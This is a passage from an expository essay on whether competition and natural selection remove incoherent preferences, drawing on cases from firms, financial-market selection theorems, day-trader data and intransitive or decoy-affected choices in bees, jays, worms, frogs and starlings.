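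By Romer's test, this change suggests that coaches had been making a mistake. It could also be self-protection, because a coach whose analysts recommend going for it has an excuse if the attempt fails. Either way, coaches took about forty years to change much after Virgil Carter and Robert Machol published evidence in 1978 that teams kicked too often.

### Whether groups are more consistent than individuals

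Firms might also do better than individuals because several people share a decision. Two reviews from 2012, Gary Charness and Matthias Sutter's *Groups Make Better Self-Interested Decisions* and Tamar Kugler and colleagues' *Are Groups More Rational than Individuals?*, compare small groups with individuals in the same experiments. Both conclude that groups generally come closer to what game theory predicts for rational, self-interested players. For example, in a game where one side can send money to the other in the hope of getting more back, groups usually send less than individuals.

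A group that shares less than an individual would may be more selfish rather than more coherent, since a generous person can have perfectly consistent preferences. Problems with a correct answer are more informative. Given a description of a person, many people judge that it is more likely to fit "bank teller and feminist" than "bank teller", though the first can't be more probable than the second. Fewer people make this mistake in pairs, and fewer still in threes, partly because a larger group is more likely to include someone who sees the point and can usually convince the others.

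Choices between gambles have no such answer, because which gamble to prefer is partly a matter of taste, and the advantage of groups largely disappears. In 1999, John Bone, John Hey and John Suckling found little difference between how often groups and individuals broke expected utility theory in risky choices. In some auction experiments, teams have done worse than individuals, bidding more than the prize was worth. So a committee is likely to help a firm with arithmetic and logic, but it may not make the firm's attitude to risk more consistent.

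### Circular votes and changes of chief executive

A group can also be inconsistent when none of its members is. Bales gives the example of a company board whose majorities preferred X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. Suppose that X is expanding the company, Y is merging it and Z is selling it, and that the chair holds a vote between two options and then a vote between the winner and the third. If the board first votes between merging and selling, merging wins and then loses to expanding. If it first votes between expanding and merging, expanding wins and then loses to selling. The chair can get any of the three results by saving that option for the last vote.

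Such circles need not be common. Three members can rank three options in 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 ways, and only 12 of these produce a circle, or about 6% if all are equally likely. Circles are impossible if the options lie along a single scale, such as the size of a budget, and each member likes an option less the further it is from their favourite on either side. They are more likely when the options differ in several ways, as expanding, merging and selling do.

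Better voting rules can't remove the problem entirely. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, any voting rule that always gives a consistent group ranking must either make one member a dictator or break one of three modest requirements. The requirements are that the rule accept any set of individual rankings, follow unanimous preferences, and rank each pair of options only by how the members rank that pair.

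Most firms appoint a chief executive who is close to a dictator, and this makes them more consistent until the chief executive changes. Grace describes a company that cycles through three chief executives who evaluate everything differently. One week it tries to expand into textiles, and the next it tries to cut everything outside its central business. The company can waste a great deal of effort even if none of the three is confused or working against the others. If it buys a textile mill for $10 million under one and sells it for $8 million under the next, it has paid $2 million to end up where it started, like the taxi passenger in Berkeley.

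However, a new chief executive who sells the mill may have learned that it loses money. In that case, the company is correcting a mistake. A reversal counts as incoherence only if it comes from a change of aims without new information.

### What accounts and bankruptcy can correct

Firms can correct mistakes in ways that shoppers can't, but these methods work best on losses that somebody can see. Accounts record what a store sold at the price it charged, not what it would have sold at another price, so the chain in the example sees a profit of $150 but not the missing $6. Supermarket shoppers have the same difficulty with their receipts. A firm can look for such losses by trying different prices in different stores, but someone there must first suspect that the experiment is worth the trouble.

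Specialists could raise that suspicion, but a firm has to want to hire them first. Romer observes that people without statistical training had little reason to think statistics would help a football team, and that successful coaches mostly relied on other skills. Replacing staff may not help either. More than 20% of coaches were replaced each year, but the new coaches had learned the same conventions, so the turnover did little to change fourth-down decisions.

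Bankruptcy is the most drastic correction and probably the least precise, because it depends on a firm's total results. A chain with good locations and cheap suppliers can survive indefinitely while pricing badly. The $16 million that the median chain gives up would ruin it only if its remaining profits were very thin and its rivals were doing better, and most of its rivals charge uniform prices too. If one chain began to set prices store by store and earned a few per cent more, the others would still have to work out that the reason was its prices rather than its locations or luck.

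## Traders with wrong beliefs and whether markets remove them

A retail chain can price badly for decades because good locations keep it profitable, but a speculator's bad trades move money directly to whoever took the other side. If competition removes mistakes anywhere, it should do so in financial markets. The market selection hypothesis is the claim that traders with worse beliefs lose wealth to traders with better ones until they no longer affect prices. It extends the as-if argument about firms to investors, and economists have used it to justify assuming that prices reflect accurate forecasts. *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (Blume and Easley, 2008) traces the hypothesis to the 1950s and 1960s, but nobody examined it formally until much later.

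### Two traders and a fair coin

Ruth and Owen bet on a fair coin. Ruth correctly believes that heads has a 50% chance, and Owen believes it has a 60% chance. They start with £100 each. Before every toss, they each stake all their money, splitting it between heads and tails in proportion to their beliefs. After the toss, they divide the whole pool in proportion to how much each of them staked on the winning side.

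On the first toss Ruth stakes £50 on each side, while Owen stakes £60 on heads and £40 on tails. If the coin lands heads, Ruth collects 50/110 of the £200 pool, which is £90.91, and Owen collects £109.09. If it lands tails, she collects 50/90 of the pool, or £111.11, and he collects £88.89. So each head multiplies the ratio of Ruth's wealth to Owen's by 5/6, and each tail multiplies it by 5/4. A head and a tail together multiply it by 25/24. After 50 heads and 50 tails she has (25/24)⁵⁰, or about 7.7, times as much as Owen.

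The expected change per toss in the logarithm of the ratio is

½ ln(0.5/0.6) + ½ ln(0.5/0.4) = 0.0204.

This number is the relative entropy of the truth with respect to Owen's beliefs. In general, if the true chance of each outcome *s* is *p*(*s*) and a trader believes it is *q*(*s*), the relative entropy is

*I* = Σ *p*(*s*) ln(*p*(*s*)/*q*(*s*)).

Relative entropy is zero only when the beliefs are exactly right, and for small errors it grows with the square of the error. If Owen believed that heads had a 51% chance, his relative entropy would be 0.0002, and Ruth would need about 10,000 tosses to build the same lead. Luck can also keep Owen ahead for a while. Even when he believes the chance is 60%, he will be ahead after 100 tosses about 14% of the time, but after 1,000 tosses the chance falls below one in a thousand.

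The market price becomes more accurate as money moves from Owen to Ruth. A ticket that pays £1 on heads costs the average of the traders' beliefs, weighted by their wealth. It starts at 55p and falls to about 51p when Ruth is 7.7 times as rich as Owen. Blume and Easley point out that the traders' shares of wealth change exactly as a person's confidence in two theories would change under Bayes' rule. But the price can't become more accurate than the best trader's belief. If Ruth had put the chance of heads at 55%, she would still have ended up with nearly everything, and the price would have settled at 55p.

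Betting in proportion to one's beliefs is sensible here because it is a version of the Kelly rule, which makes wealth grow as fast as possible in the long run. An expected utility maximizer whose utility is the logarithm of their wealth also bets this way.

### What the theorems require

The result doesn't depend on traders using this rule. Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, studied a market in which some traders have correct expectations, and showed that, among equally patient traders, everyone who survives has them. To survive here means that a trader's consumption does not dwindle to nothing. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, extended the result to a broad class of economies with three features:

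- Markets are complete, so traders can buy or sell a claim on every possible future event.
- Everyone is equally patient, which means that they discount the future at the same rate.
- The total amount available to consume neither grows without limit nor shrinks towards zero.

How much traders dislike risk makes no difference to whether the market removes them. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley 2007) gives the intuition. Owen is certain that, in the long run, 60% of tosses will be heads. He thinks a future in which half are heads is impossible, so he is willing to sell everything he would own in that future for more in the futures he expects. Complete markets let him make that trade, and when half the tosses do turn out to be heads, he has already sold what he would have owned.

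Owen would do much better in the long run if he learned. Suppose he starts with no idea how the coin is weighted and updates by Bayes' rule, so that after 100 tosses with 50 heads he puts the chance of heads at 51/102. By then he has about an eighth of Ruth's wealth, no better than if he had kept believing the chance was 60%. But his errors shrink as he learns. After 10,000 tosses he would typically have about an eightieth of her wealth, whereas if he had never changed his mind he would have effectively nothing. His share of the wealth still shrinks toward zero, because Ruth had the right belief from the start. Similarly, Blume and Easley found that a Bayesian who has more unknowns to estimate loses out to one who has fewer, even if both eventually learn the truth.

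### Differences in saving and missing markets

If people differ in patience, a bad forecaster can win by saving more. Suppose Ruth spends 5% of her wealth before each toss and Owen, who still believes in 60%, spends 2%. After 100 tosses with 50 heads, Owen has about 2.9 times as much as Ruth. In Blume and Easley's general formula, each trader has a survival index,

ln *β* − *I*,

where *β* is the trader's discount factor (what they think a benefit next period is worth as a fraction of the same benefit now) and *I* is the relative entropy of their beliefs. Everyone whose index is below the highest one vanishes. Ruth's *β* is 0.95, which gives her an index of −0.051. Owen's is 0.98, and his index is −0.041 despite his mistake. As his share of the wealth approaches 100%, the price of the heads ticket approaches 60p and stays wrong for ever.

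Ruth has not done badly by her own standards, since she preferred to enjoy her money early and did so. The market rewards accumulating wealth, but a perfectly coherent person may have little desire to do so.

Wrong beliefs can also change how much people save. Blume and Easley construct an example in which two equally patient traders buy an asset that always doubles their money. One knows this, while the other always believes that it triples their money. Both prefer to save more when they expect a higher return, so the accurate trader saves a quarter of their wealth each period and the optimist saves three-eighths. The accurate trader's share of their combined wealth therefore falls from a half to 40% after one period and to less than 2% after ten.

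Here the accurate trader cannot profit from the optimist's mistake. There is only one asset, and no way to bet that it will double money rather than triple it. If such a bet existed, the optimist would take the other side and lose. Real markets have similar gaps. For example, someone who thinks houses in their town are overpriced usually cannot profit from a fall. The one-asset example is contrived, as Blume and Easley admit, and missing markets do not always protect traders with wrong beliefs. Sandroni noted that traders with logarithmic utility and correct expectations still have an advantage when markets are incomplete. Such traders save the same fraction of their wealth whatever return they expect.

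### Overconfident traders and rewarded risk

Markets pay people to bear risk, so a trader who underestimates risk may earn more than one who judges it correctly. Economists call people who trade on worthless information as if it were useful "noise traders". *Noise Trader Risk in Financial Markets* (De Long, Shleifer and colleagues, 1989) describes how these traders create some of the risk that they profit from. Their moods are unpredictable, so prices may move further from an asset's real value before returning to it, which deters better-informed traders from betting heavily against them. *The Survival of Noise Traders in Financial Markets* (De Long, Shleifer and colleagues, 1991) argues that traders who misjudge how much returns vary can come to dominate the market, holding a large share of its wealth with a probability close to one, as long as they don't affect prices.

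Blume and Easley object that a high average return does not ensure survival. For example, a bet on a fair coin that gains 80% on heads and loses 50% on tails gains 15% on average. But a trader who stakes everything on it each time will turn £100 into £90 after one head and one tail, and will typically go broke. Taking more risk raises average wealth by making a few people very rich while most people lose.

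De Long and colleagues knew that each overconfident trader would probably fall behind, but they relied on a lucky few to raise the whole group's share of wealth. Blume and Easley reply that this works only with an infinite number of traders, because in any group of fixed size the lucky ones also lose in the end. In the example, about 18% of the traders would be ahead after 100 rounds, 0.4% after 1,000 and practically none after 10,000. Blume and Easley are right about the limit, but 1,000 rounds may be longer than a career, so a large group of overconfident traders could survive for a long time. They also object that overconfident traders who owned most of the market's wealth would affect prices, and accurate traders could then take advantage of them.

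Kogan, Ross and colleagues (2004), in *The Price Impact and Survival of Irrational Traders*, did let the traders affect prices, and found that moderate optimists could still win. Two traders share an economy with one risky stock, and each cares only about their wealth at the end. Both are more cautious than the Kelly rule recommends, so the accurate one holds a portfolio that grows more slowly than it could. The other overestimates the growth of the stock's dividend, and this error pushes them back towards the portfolio that grows fastest. Let *γ* measure aversion to risk, with 1 for logarithmic utility and higher values for more cautious people. Let *σ* be the volatility of the dividend, and suppose that the optimist overestimates its growth rate by *ησ*². The optimist drives out the accurate trader if

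0 < *η* < 2(*γ* − 1).

If *γ* is 2 and *σ* is 15% a year, the optimist can overestimate growth by up to 4.5 percentage points a year and still win. Pessimists lose, and so do traders who overestimate growth by more than that.

This depends on traders consuming nothing until the end. In *Market Selection*, Kogan, Ross and colleagues (2009) let traders with identical tastes consume throughout. They found that the better forecaster wins if either risk aversion or total resources stays within some limit. If neither does, a bad forecaster can survive even in complete markets. Traders who become extremely averse to risk stop making the large bets that would let one ruin the other.

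Traders with wrong beliefs may go on distorting prices after they have lost nearly all their money. In an example from Kogan and colleagues, a trader with almost no wealth spends it all on claims that pay mainly if the economy does very badly. Those claims are expensive because everyone else badly needs the money in a disaster, and buying even a few of them makes everyone else poorer in that case. The price of the stock, measured against a safe bond, falls by about half, however small the trader's wealth. Under the stricter definition of price impact that Kogan and colleagues later adopted, such effects fade in the long run if aversion to risk is limited.

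### Day traders in Taiwan

Day traders buy and sell the same shares within a day. In *The cross-section of speculator skill*, Barber, Lee and colleagues (2014) used data from 1992 to 2006 to rank day traders in Taiwan by their returns in one year and measure their returns in the next. The 500 best went on to earn 0.379% a day after fees. The worst lost 0.289% a day, 0.115% from trading and the rest from fees. At that rate, a trader would lose about a quarter of their money in 100 trading days. Fewer than 1% of day traders could be relied on to make money after fees.

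These results support part of the hypothesis. Some traders are better than others, and their advantage lasts into the following year, so money moves from worse traders to better ones. But most of what the worst traders lost went to fees rather than to better forecasters.

Evidence that losing traders leave the market, as the hypothesis predicts, is harder to find. Barber, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Learning, Fast or Slow*, tested the idea that people trade at a loss to find out whether they have talent, which could be a reasonable investment. As that idea predicts, day traders who lost money were more likely to quit than those who made it. However, day traders as a group lost money, and 74% of the trading came from people with a history of losses. Barber and his co-authors think overconfidence and biased learning explain this better, since overconfident traders credit gains to skill and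 blame losses on luck.

Even an unbiased trader would learn slowly from losses. If daily returns typically vary by 2.5% either way, a trader who loses 0.289% a day on average will need about 300 trading days before the losses clearly exceed what bad luck could produce.

The theorems also assume a fixed group of traders who live forever, so anyone who loses everything is gone for good. In real markets, new people keep arriving with savings they earned elsewhere and no trading record to learn from, so bad traders can persist as a group even if each one loses money and quits. If 100,000 new losers start each year and 40% of the existing ones quit, their number will settle at 250,000. Faster quitting would make the group smaller, but it would disappear only if people stopped joining. For that to happen, newcomers would have to hear about the quitters' losses, and people who have lost money probably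 talk about it less than people who have won.

### Accurate beliefs and coherent choices

None of this selects directly for coherence, because every trader in the main theorems already maximizes expected utility, including the ones who vanish. Owen consistently values a £1 ticket on heads at 60p and one on tails at 40p, however anyone describes them, so nobody can sell him a set of bets certain to lose. He still loses nearly everything because the coin is fair.

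An incoherent trader can outlast Owen. Blume and Easley note that some rational investment rules do not make wealth grow as fast as possible, and that traders who use them can lose out to traders whose rules are not rational. Suppose a framing effect makes Nina believe that heads has a 55% chance when the offer mentions heads first and a 45% chance when it mentions tails first, though the wording has nothing to do with how the coin lands. She is never more than five percentage points from the truth, while Owen is always ten points away. If they bet against each other, she will typically have about 4.7 times his wealth after 100 tosses.

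A bookmaker who controlled the wording could run a money pump on Nina by buying a heads ticket from her for 45p after mentioning tails first, then selling it back to her for 55p after mentioning heads first. Nina's incoherence therefore costs her money only if somebody exploits it on purpose, while Owen's false belief costs him money against anyone who knows better.

A well-known violation of expected utility theory can also survive in some market models. Many people are ambiguity-averse, meaning that they prefer known odds to unknown ones. Suppose someone thinks the chance of heads is anywhere from 40% to 60% and judges each bet by the worst case. They will refuse to pay 45p for a ticket that pays £1 on heads, or for one that pays £1 on tails, although anyone with a single estimate of the odds would consider at least one of them a bargain. Blume and Easley describe work by the economist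 Scott Condie on markets that contain both ambiguity-averse traders and expected utility maximizers with correct beliefs. If the economy's total resources are certain, the ambiguity-averse traders can keep their money safe, make no bets and survive, with no effect on prices. If total resources are uncertain, somebody has to bear that risk and earns a reward for it. The ambiguity-averse traders either avoid the risk and miss the reward, or accept it while acting on beliefs that are too pessimistic. Either way, they lose out to the traders with correct beliefs.

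## Animals that choose in circles and what natural selection rewards

Bad traders have been losing money in markets for only a few centuries, and new ones keep arriving. Natural selection has shaped how animals find food and mates for hundreds of millions of years, and an animal that chooses badly leaves fewer descendants to repeat its mistakes. If optimization removes incoherence, animals should choose consistently. Most seem to, but some choose in circles, preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, and others change their choice when an experimenter adds an option they don't want. Several biologists and economists argue that selection can favour such behaviour.

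### Bees, jays and worms

Shafir (1994), in *Intransitivity of preferences in honey bees*, offered 15 bees pairs of artificial flowers. The four flowers, A to D, had progressively deeper tubes and larger rewards of sugar water. Three bees preferred A to B, B to C and C to D, but D to A.

Tversky's rule would produce this pattern if a bee ignored small differences in reward but not the large one between A and D. Shafir concluded that these bees compared flowers one feature at a time rather than giving each flower a fixed value. The choices of the other 12 bees fitted either account.

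The ecologist Thomas Waite ran a similar test on 12 wild gray jays in Ontario, which collect food and store it for the winter. A jay could see into two wire-mesh tubes but enter only one per visit. Option *a* was one raisin 28 cm inside, *b* was two raisins at 42 cm, and *c* was three raisins at 56 cm. The jays presumably felt less safe the further in they went. Each bird chose 50 times between each pair of options.

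All 12 jays chose *a* over *b* and *b* over *c* more than half the time, on average 71% and 82%. If each bird had a fixed ranking, it should have strongly preferred *a* to *c*, but the jays chose *a* only 48% of the time. Five of them chose *c* more often than *a*, which completes a circle. Waite suggests that the birds may take the safer option unless the dangerous one is much more valuable.

The triangle inequality from the dispute over Tversky's gambles implies that P(*a*, *b*) + P(*b*, *c*) − P(*a*, *c*) can't exceed 1 for a bird that only switches between transitive rankings. The jays' average was 0.71 + 0.82 − 0.48 = 1.05. Eight birds were above 1, but with 50 choices per pair, luck can easily move one bird's total by 0.1. One bird reached 1.30, which luck is unlikely to explain. But Waite tested each pair in a separate block of visits, so a bird whose preferences changed between blocks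 could exceed 1 without ever having circular preferences.

The clearest example of circular choice comes from a millimetre-long worm, *C. elegans*. *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects* reports that worms preferred the odour trimethylthiazole to isoamyl alcohol, and isoamyl alcohol to diacetyl, but diacetyl to trimethylthiazole. The experimenters traced the effect to single sensory neurons, in which one odour changes the response to another. They adjusted the doses until the circle appeared, much as Tversky spaced his gambles to elicit circular choices from people.

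Animals that face more natural choices usually rank their options consistently. *Mate choice in convict cichlids is transitive* reports a 2013 experiment in which 36 of 40 female fish ranked three males without a circle. Random choice would have produced about 30 such rankings, because two of the eight possible patterns are circular. *Principles of Economic Rationality in Mice* reports no violations of consistent ranking when mice chose between rewards that differed in size or in probability. In *Mate choice in fruit flies is rational and adaptive*, Arbuthnott, Fedina and colleagues (2017) found that male flies ranked females from different genetic lines in a single order. Following that order gave the males more offspring, so selection would favor a consistent ranking.

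### A decoy among the frogs

Female túngara frogs choose mates by their calls and tend to prefer long, low croaks in quick succession. *Irrational mate choice* (Lea and Ryan, 2015) tested whether an unattractive call could change their choice between two better ones. According to Science News' *Decoy switches frogs' mating call preference*, call B was the quickest, A was intermediate, and C, the decoy, was low but slow. A 2025 study, *Factors Modulating the Occurrence of the Selective-Value Effect*, extends the search for such biases to capuchin monkeys.

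| Calls on offer | Chose A | Chose B | Chose C | Number of choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | 37% | 63% | – | 118 |
| A or C | 84% | – | 16% | 90 |
| B or C | – | 69% | 31% | 90 |
| A, B or C | 55% | 28% | 17% | 40 |
| A or B, with C playing out of reach | 61% | 39% | – | 79 |

In pairs, the frogs preferred B to A and A to C, which is transitive. But when they could also hear C, most of them chose A over B, even when C came from the ceiling, where they couldn't reach it. This violates regularity, the rule that adding an option should never make an existing one more popular. No fixed ranking of the three calls can explain these choices.

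In UT Austin's *Froggy Went a Courtin'* (2015), Lea suggests that females use a simple rule, such as avoiding the extreme option, because predators force them to choose quickly. The economist Paulo Natenzon thinks the frogs may be making good use of poor information. According to Science News, a female hears the calls in succession and may not be able to judge how good each male is. Some pairs are easier to compare than others. Frogs made the fewest mistakes between A and C, which sound alike, with 16% choosing the worse call.

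Natenzon (2015), in *Comment on “Irrationality in mate choice revealed by túngara frogs”*, supposes that a frog can tell only that A is better than C. Before she listens, six rankings of the three males are equally likely. Once she knows that A beats C, three remain: B > A > C, A > B > C and A > C > B. A is the best in two of them, so she should choose A. If C is silent, she lacks this evidence and must rely on whatever she can hear of A and B.

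His account fits the data, but he devised it after seeing them. It also assumes that the frogs treat the three recordings as random males from one population. A direct test would be to let the frogs listen for longer, because better information should weaken the effect of the decoy. The experimenters inferred the frogs' ranking from their choices between two calls at a time. Nobody measured how many offspring the males behind such calls would father, so neither side can say whether the switch harms a female.

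### Hungry starlings

A person may prefer lamb to ice cream before dinner, then prefer ice cream to coffee and coffee to lamb after it. These choices form a circle, but they aren't inconsistent, because dinner has changed what the person wants. Schuck-Paim, Pompilio and Kacelnik (2004), in *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice*, argue that many animal experiments overlook this. Experimenters can describe options to people, but have to train animals by letting them eat from each one. Adding an option during training therefore also changes how well fed the animals are.

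Starlings chose between a larger amount of food after a long delay and a smaller amount after a short one. Both options had the same ratio of food to delay. Birds that had eaten less preferred the larger amount more strongly, even without a decoy.

In another experiment, six birds trained with each of two decoys in turn, one of which supplied less food. As a group, the birds tended to prefer the larger amount more strongly when training with the poorer decoy had left them hungrier, although with so few birds the difference was only borderline significant. When the experimenters gave a second group of six extra food to make up the difference, the effect disappeared. Groups this small could miss a weak effect, but hunger explains the results without any inconsistency in the birds' choices.

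### Private luck and shared luck

These experiments leave open what selection should produce. For choices under risk, the economist Arthur Robson (1996) found in *A biological basis for expected and non-expected utility* that selection in a fixed environment favours whichever type has the most offspring on average. Animals of that type will value food according to the offspring it leads to, and choose between gambles as expected utility theory requires. This no longer holds when chance affects the whole population at once.

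Suppose animals die after breeding and their offspring inherit their choices. A safe nest site yields 2 offspring, and a risky one yields either 1 or 3.5, with equal chances.

If each animal has its own coin, for example because a predator finds only some nests, a large group of risk-takers will average 2.25 offspring each per generation. After 20 generations, the group will be about ten times as large as a safe group that started at the same size.

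Now suppose that the same chance event, such as the weather, decides the outcome for everyone. The risk-takers multiply by 3.5 in a good year and by 1 in a bad year, so over one of each they multiply by 3.5, while the safe group multiplies by 4. The risk-takers' average growth is the geometric mean, √3.5, or 1.87 a generation. After ten good years and ten bad ones, they will be about a quarter as numerous as the safe group.

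The individual faces the same gamble in both cases, but selection favours taking it in one and refusing it in the other. Collins, in *Impatience and aggregate risk*, gives a starker case, in which everyone has either no children or two, depending on a coin flip. If each person flips their own coin, the population stays about the same size, but if everyone shares one coin, the population almost certainly dies out.

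Selection can even favour an option that looks worse in every respect. Suppose animals choose between a private coin, tossed separately for each animal, that yields 1 or 3.5 offspring, and a shared coin, tossed once a generation for all of them, that yields 1.1 or 3.6. An animal that counts only its own offspring should take the shared coin. But in the long run, animals that do so will multiply by √(1.1 × 3.6), or 1.99, a generation, against 2.25 for those that take the private one.

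Shared luck can also break the independence axiom. Suppose a type of animal takes the risky site a third of the time, with each animal deciding at random. The type will average 2.5 offspring in good years and 1.67 in bad ones, which multiply to 4.17, compared with 4 for the safe type. An expected utility maximizer who prefers the safe site to the risky one would never prefer a one-third chance of the risky site to certain safety, but selection favours animals that behave as if they did, a strategy biologists call bet-hedging.

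The inconsistency disappears if we count an animal's share of the next generation instead of its number of offspring. Once the mixed type is common, a safe nest yields 2/2.5 = 0.8 times the average number of offspring in good years and 2/1.67 = 1.2 times the average in bad ones. A risky nest yields 1.4 times the average in good years and 0.6 in bad ones. Both nests average 1, so an animal that cared about its share would be indifferent and could reasonably choose at random. As with Broome's Maurice, whether the animal is coherent depends on how we describe the outcomes.

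Nobody knows how much of the risk our ancestors faced was shared, like droughts and epidemics, rather than private, like hunting accidents. *Idiosyncratic and Aggregate Risk in Age-Structured Populations* (2019) explains that the theory predicts more caution about shared risks than about private ones. The theory doesn't directly explain the Allais paradox, whose gambles are purely private.

### Foods that come and go

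Eating takes time, so an animal's next meal depends partly on what it eats now. McNamara, Trimmer and Houston (2014) showed in *Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour* that an animal can choose in circles and still get food at the highest possible rate, because a food may soon disappear or a better one may soon return.

| Food | Energy | Time to eat | When available |
|---|---|---|---|
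| Berry | 3 units | 1 minute | Briefly, once an hour |
| Grub | 4 units | 2 minutes | Always |
| Nut | 9 units | 6 minutes | Briefly, once an hour |

An animal offered a berry or a grub should take the berry, because it supplies 3 units a minute, while grubs supply 2 and will still be there afterwards. Offered a grub or a nut, it should take the grub, because six minutes of eating grubs yields 12 units and the nut yields only 9. But if a berry and a nut appear together and there are no grubs, the animal will have nothing else to eat for the rest of the hour, so it should take the nut, which has more food in total. It therefore prefers berry to grub, grub to nut, and nut to berry.

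If all three are present, the animal should take the berry and then go back to grubs. Adding grubs changes its choice from the nut to the berry, even though it does not choose a grub at that moment. Túngara frogs' choices changed in a similar way when they heard the decoy.

Nobody could run a money pump on this animal, because the exploiter would have to keep grubs available throughout the trades, and the animal would then rank the foods in a fixed order: berry, grub, nut. The University of Bristol compares the animal to a developer who renovates one house at a time, and whose best purchase now depends on which other houses will be for sale and how long each takes to renovate.

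Houston, McNamara and Steer (2007), in *Violations of transitivity under fitness maximization*, showed that circular choices can also arise because an option the animal doesn't currently want protects it against a later run of bad luck. A well-fed bird can risk choosing an unreliable food if a reliable one will still be there when its reserves run low. If the alternative is also unreliable, the bird may need to be more careful now.

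In these models the animal is coherent about whole strategies, and looks incoherent only to someone who treats each choice as separate. Fawcett, Fallenstein and colleagues make the same point about the axioms, which concern one-off choices, in *The evolution of decision rules in complex environments*. In most laboratory tests, the foods on offer don't indicate what will be available later, but the animal may respond as if they did.

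A rule that works in the wild can leave an animal with less food in a laboratory. Vasconcelos, Monteiro and Kacelnik (2015), in *Irrational choice and the value of information*, let starlings choose between two options that might or might not give food after a delay. The birds preferred the option with the lower chance of food if it signalled straight away whether food was coming, although they could not use the information. In the wild they often could, since a predator that knows its prey will escape can give up the chase and look for something else.

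These models show that selection could favour circular choice, but not that it did so in any particular species. Waite, who built a model of this kind for his jays, did not claim that their choices were adaptive. Fawcett and colleagues warn against explanations that merely fit the facts, and propose testing the prediction that such biases are stronger in animals whose food comes and goes, such as fruit or nectar eaters, than in grazers.

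### Feelings on a limited scale

Another group of models starts from the limits of perception. Robson (2001) asks why evolution would give animals anything like a utility function, and whether it would adjust to circumstances. Suppose foods are worth from 0 to 100 units, and an animal has ten distinguishable levels of pleasure that each cover 10 units. The animal can't tell a food worth 52 from one worth 58. In summer, when every food is worth between 50 and 70, it has only two useful levels. Two random foods will then feel the same half the time, and if the animal guesses when they do, it will choose the worse one a quarter of the time.

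If the animal's feelings adjust so that the ten levels cover only the summer range, each level covers 2 units, and the animal chooses wrongly only one time in twenty. But a food worth 60 will feel average in summer, while a food worth 40 will feel wonderful in a poor season, when nothing is worth more. If the animal later meets both foods and goes by how good they felt, it will choose the worse one.

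In 2007, the economists Luis Rayo and Gary Becker worked out the best design for a creature whose feelings have upper and lower limits and who can't distinguish feelings that are too similar. Its happiness should depend on how an outcome compares with what it could expect, and that benchmark should move with its circumstances. Nick Netzer showed in 2009 that feelings should be most sensitive in the range where choices most often fall, but should keep some extra sensitivity for rarer cases, where coarse feelings would cause larger mistakes.

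Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels made a related argument in 2006. They argued that an animal that doesn't know exactly how its actions affect its reproduction will do better if it wants food or status for their own sake, and if the strength of those wants depends on the options in front of it.

Animals do make the mistake in the summer example. Fawcett and colleagues cite experiments in which birds, insects and fish preferred whichever food they had found when hungry, even if the alternative was equally or more profitable. They explain that an animal with low reserves is probably living in poor conditions, when choosing well matters most, so it makes sense to learn more strongly from food found then. Halpern and Seeman (2016), in *A Comment on “The Ecological Rationality of State-Dependent Valuation”*, object that showing a mechanism could evolve does not show that selection would favour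 it. For that, one must show that it beats simpler strategies, and they propose some.

In all of these models, incoherence results from the limits of the agent's mind. This fits Yudkowsky's caveat that optimization removes only the incoherence an agent can drop with a reasonable amount of computation. A creature that perceived more finely, or remembered amounts instead of feelings, would gain less from adjusting its scale.

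### How small an advantage selection can act on

Even if coherence would help an animal, selection may be too weak to produce it. Geneticists measure the proportional advantage of one inherited variant over another with the selection coefficient, *s*. When *s* is 0.001, carriers leave 0.1% more surviving offspring, or one extra for every 500 carriers who would otherwise have had two each.

A population of *N* breeding individuals has 2*N* copies of each gene, and the number of copies of any variant rises and falls by chance. If a variant's selective advantage, *s*, is much less than 1/(2*N*), chance outweighs it. Geneticists often take *N* to be about 10,000 for our ancestors, which puts the threshold at 1 in 20,000.

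A person who eats three meals a day has about 1,100 a year. If losing a given share of one's food reduces the number of one's offspring by the same share, which probably overstates the harm, an inconsistency that made a person miss one meal a year would have an *s* of about 0.001. One that made them miss much less than a meal every 18 years would have too little effect for selection to act on.

Selection can act on an advantage of 0.001, but slowly and unreliably. A new variant with that advantage disappears by chance about 499 times in 500, because at first only one individual carries it. If it does spread through the whole population, this takes about

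(2/*s*) ln(2*N*) = 2,000 × 9.9 = 19,800 generations.

At 25 years a generation, that is nearly half a million years. Traits that depend on many genes can change much faster, because selection can act on existing differences without one new variant having to spread. Gradient training also avoids this delay, because it adjusts all of a network's weights directly.

Grace's remark that hundreds of thousands of years did not whip humans into coherence is therefore weak evidence about small inconsistencies, because selection could barely have spread one helpful variant in that time. But weak selection can't be the whole explanation. The worms, bees and frogs suggest that context-dependent choice is much older than humans, so selection has had far longer to remove it. Many species also have much larger populations, in which selection can act on much smaller advantages, as small as 1 in 2 million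 if a million individuals breed. Where circular choices persist in such species, either they barely harm fitness or the rules that produce them are useful.

### Whether coherent replicators win

*Agency and Coherence*, a speculative forum post, argues that selection favours coherence. It imagines a population of replicators whose random reflexes each turn one situation into another. Some replicators go round in circles, undoing what they have just done. Others never double back, so they reach useful situations more reliably and leave more copies. Once coherent replicators are common, they also exploit the incoherent ones, which increases the pressure to be coherent.

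The first half of the argument depends on how long the chains of action are. A commenter on the post compares an agent that takes 1 unit of time per step and never slips with one that takes 0.99 units but slips on 1% of its steps. The faster agent has a slightly better than even chance of completing 68 steps without a slip (0.99⁶⁸ ≈ 0.505), so it usually wins races up to that length. The careful agent usually wins longer ones. A bee choosing between two flowers is in a very short race compared with an agent carrying out a plan of hundreds of steps.

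The argument also assumes that the winners of successive contests keep getting better. *Adaptive evolution of nontransitive fitness in yeast* describes an exception. Yeast cells carrying a "killer" virus evolved under selection both among the viruses inside each cell and among the cells themselves. The resulting populations were less fit than their ancestors, even though each step had been an improvement over the one before.

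The second half of the argument requires another agent that can exploit the incoherence. A male túngara frog might do this by calling beside a less attractive rival, and in 2015 Lea planned to test whether males do this. Even if they do, females lose only if the male they are drawn to is a worse mate. The exploiter must also gain enough to justify the effort, so rivals can put only limited pressure on an animal whose mistakes are small.

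*Agency and Coherence* adds that most machine learning models train without rivals looking for their weaknesses, so they face less pressure to become coherent. Its author still expects that pressure to add up with enough training.

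## False alarms and other biases that may have paid

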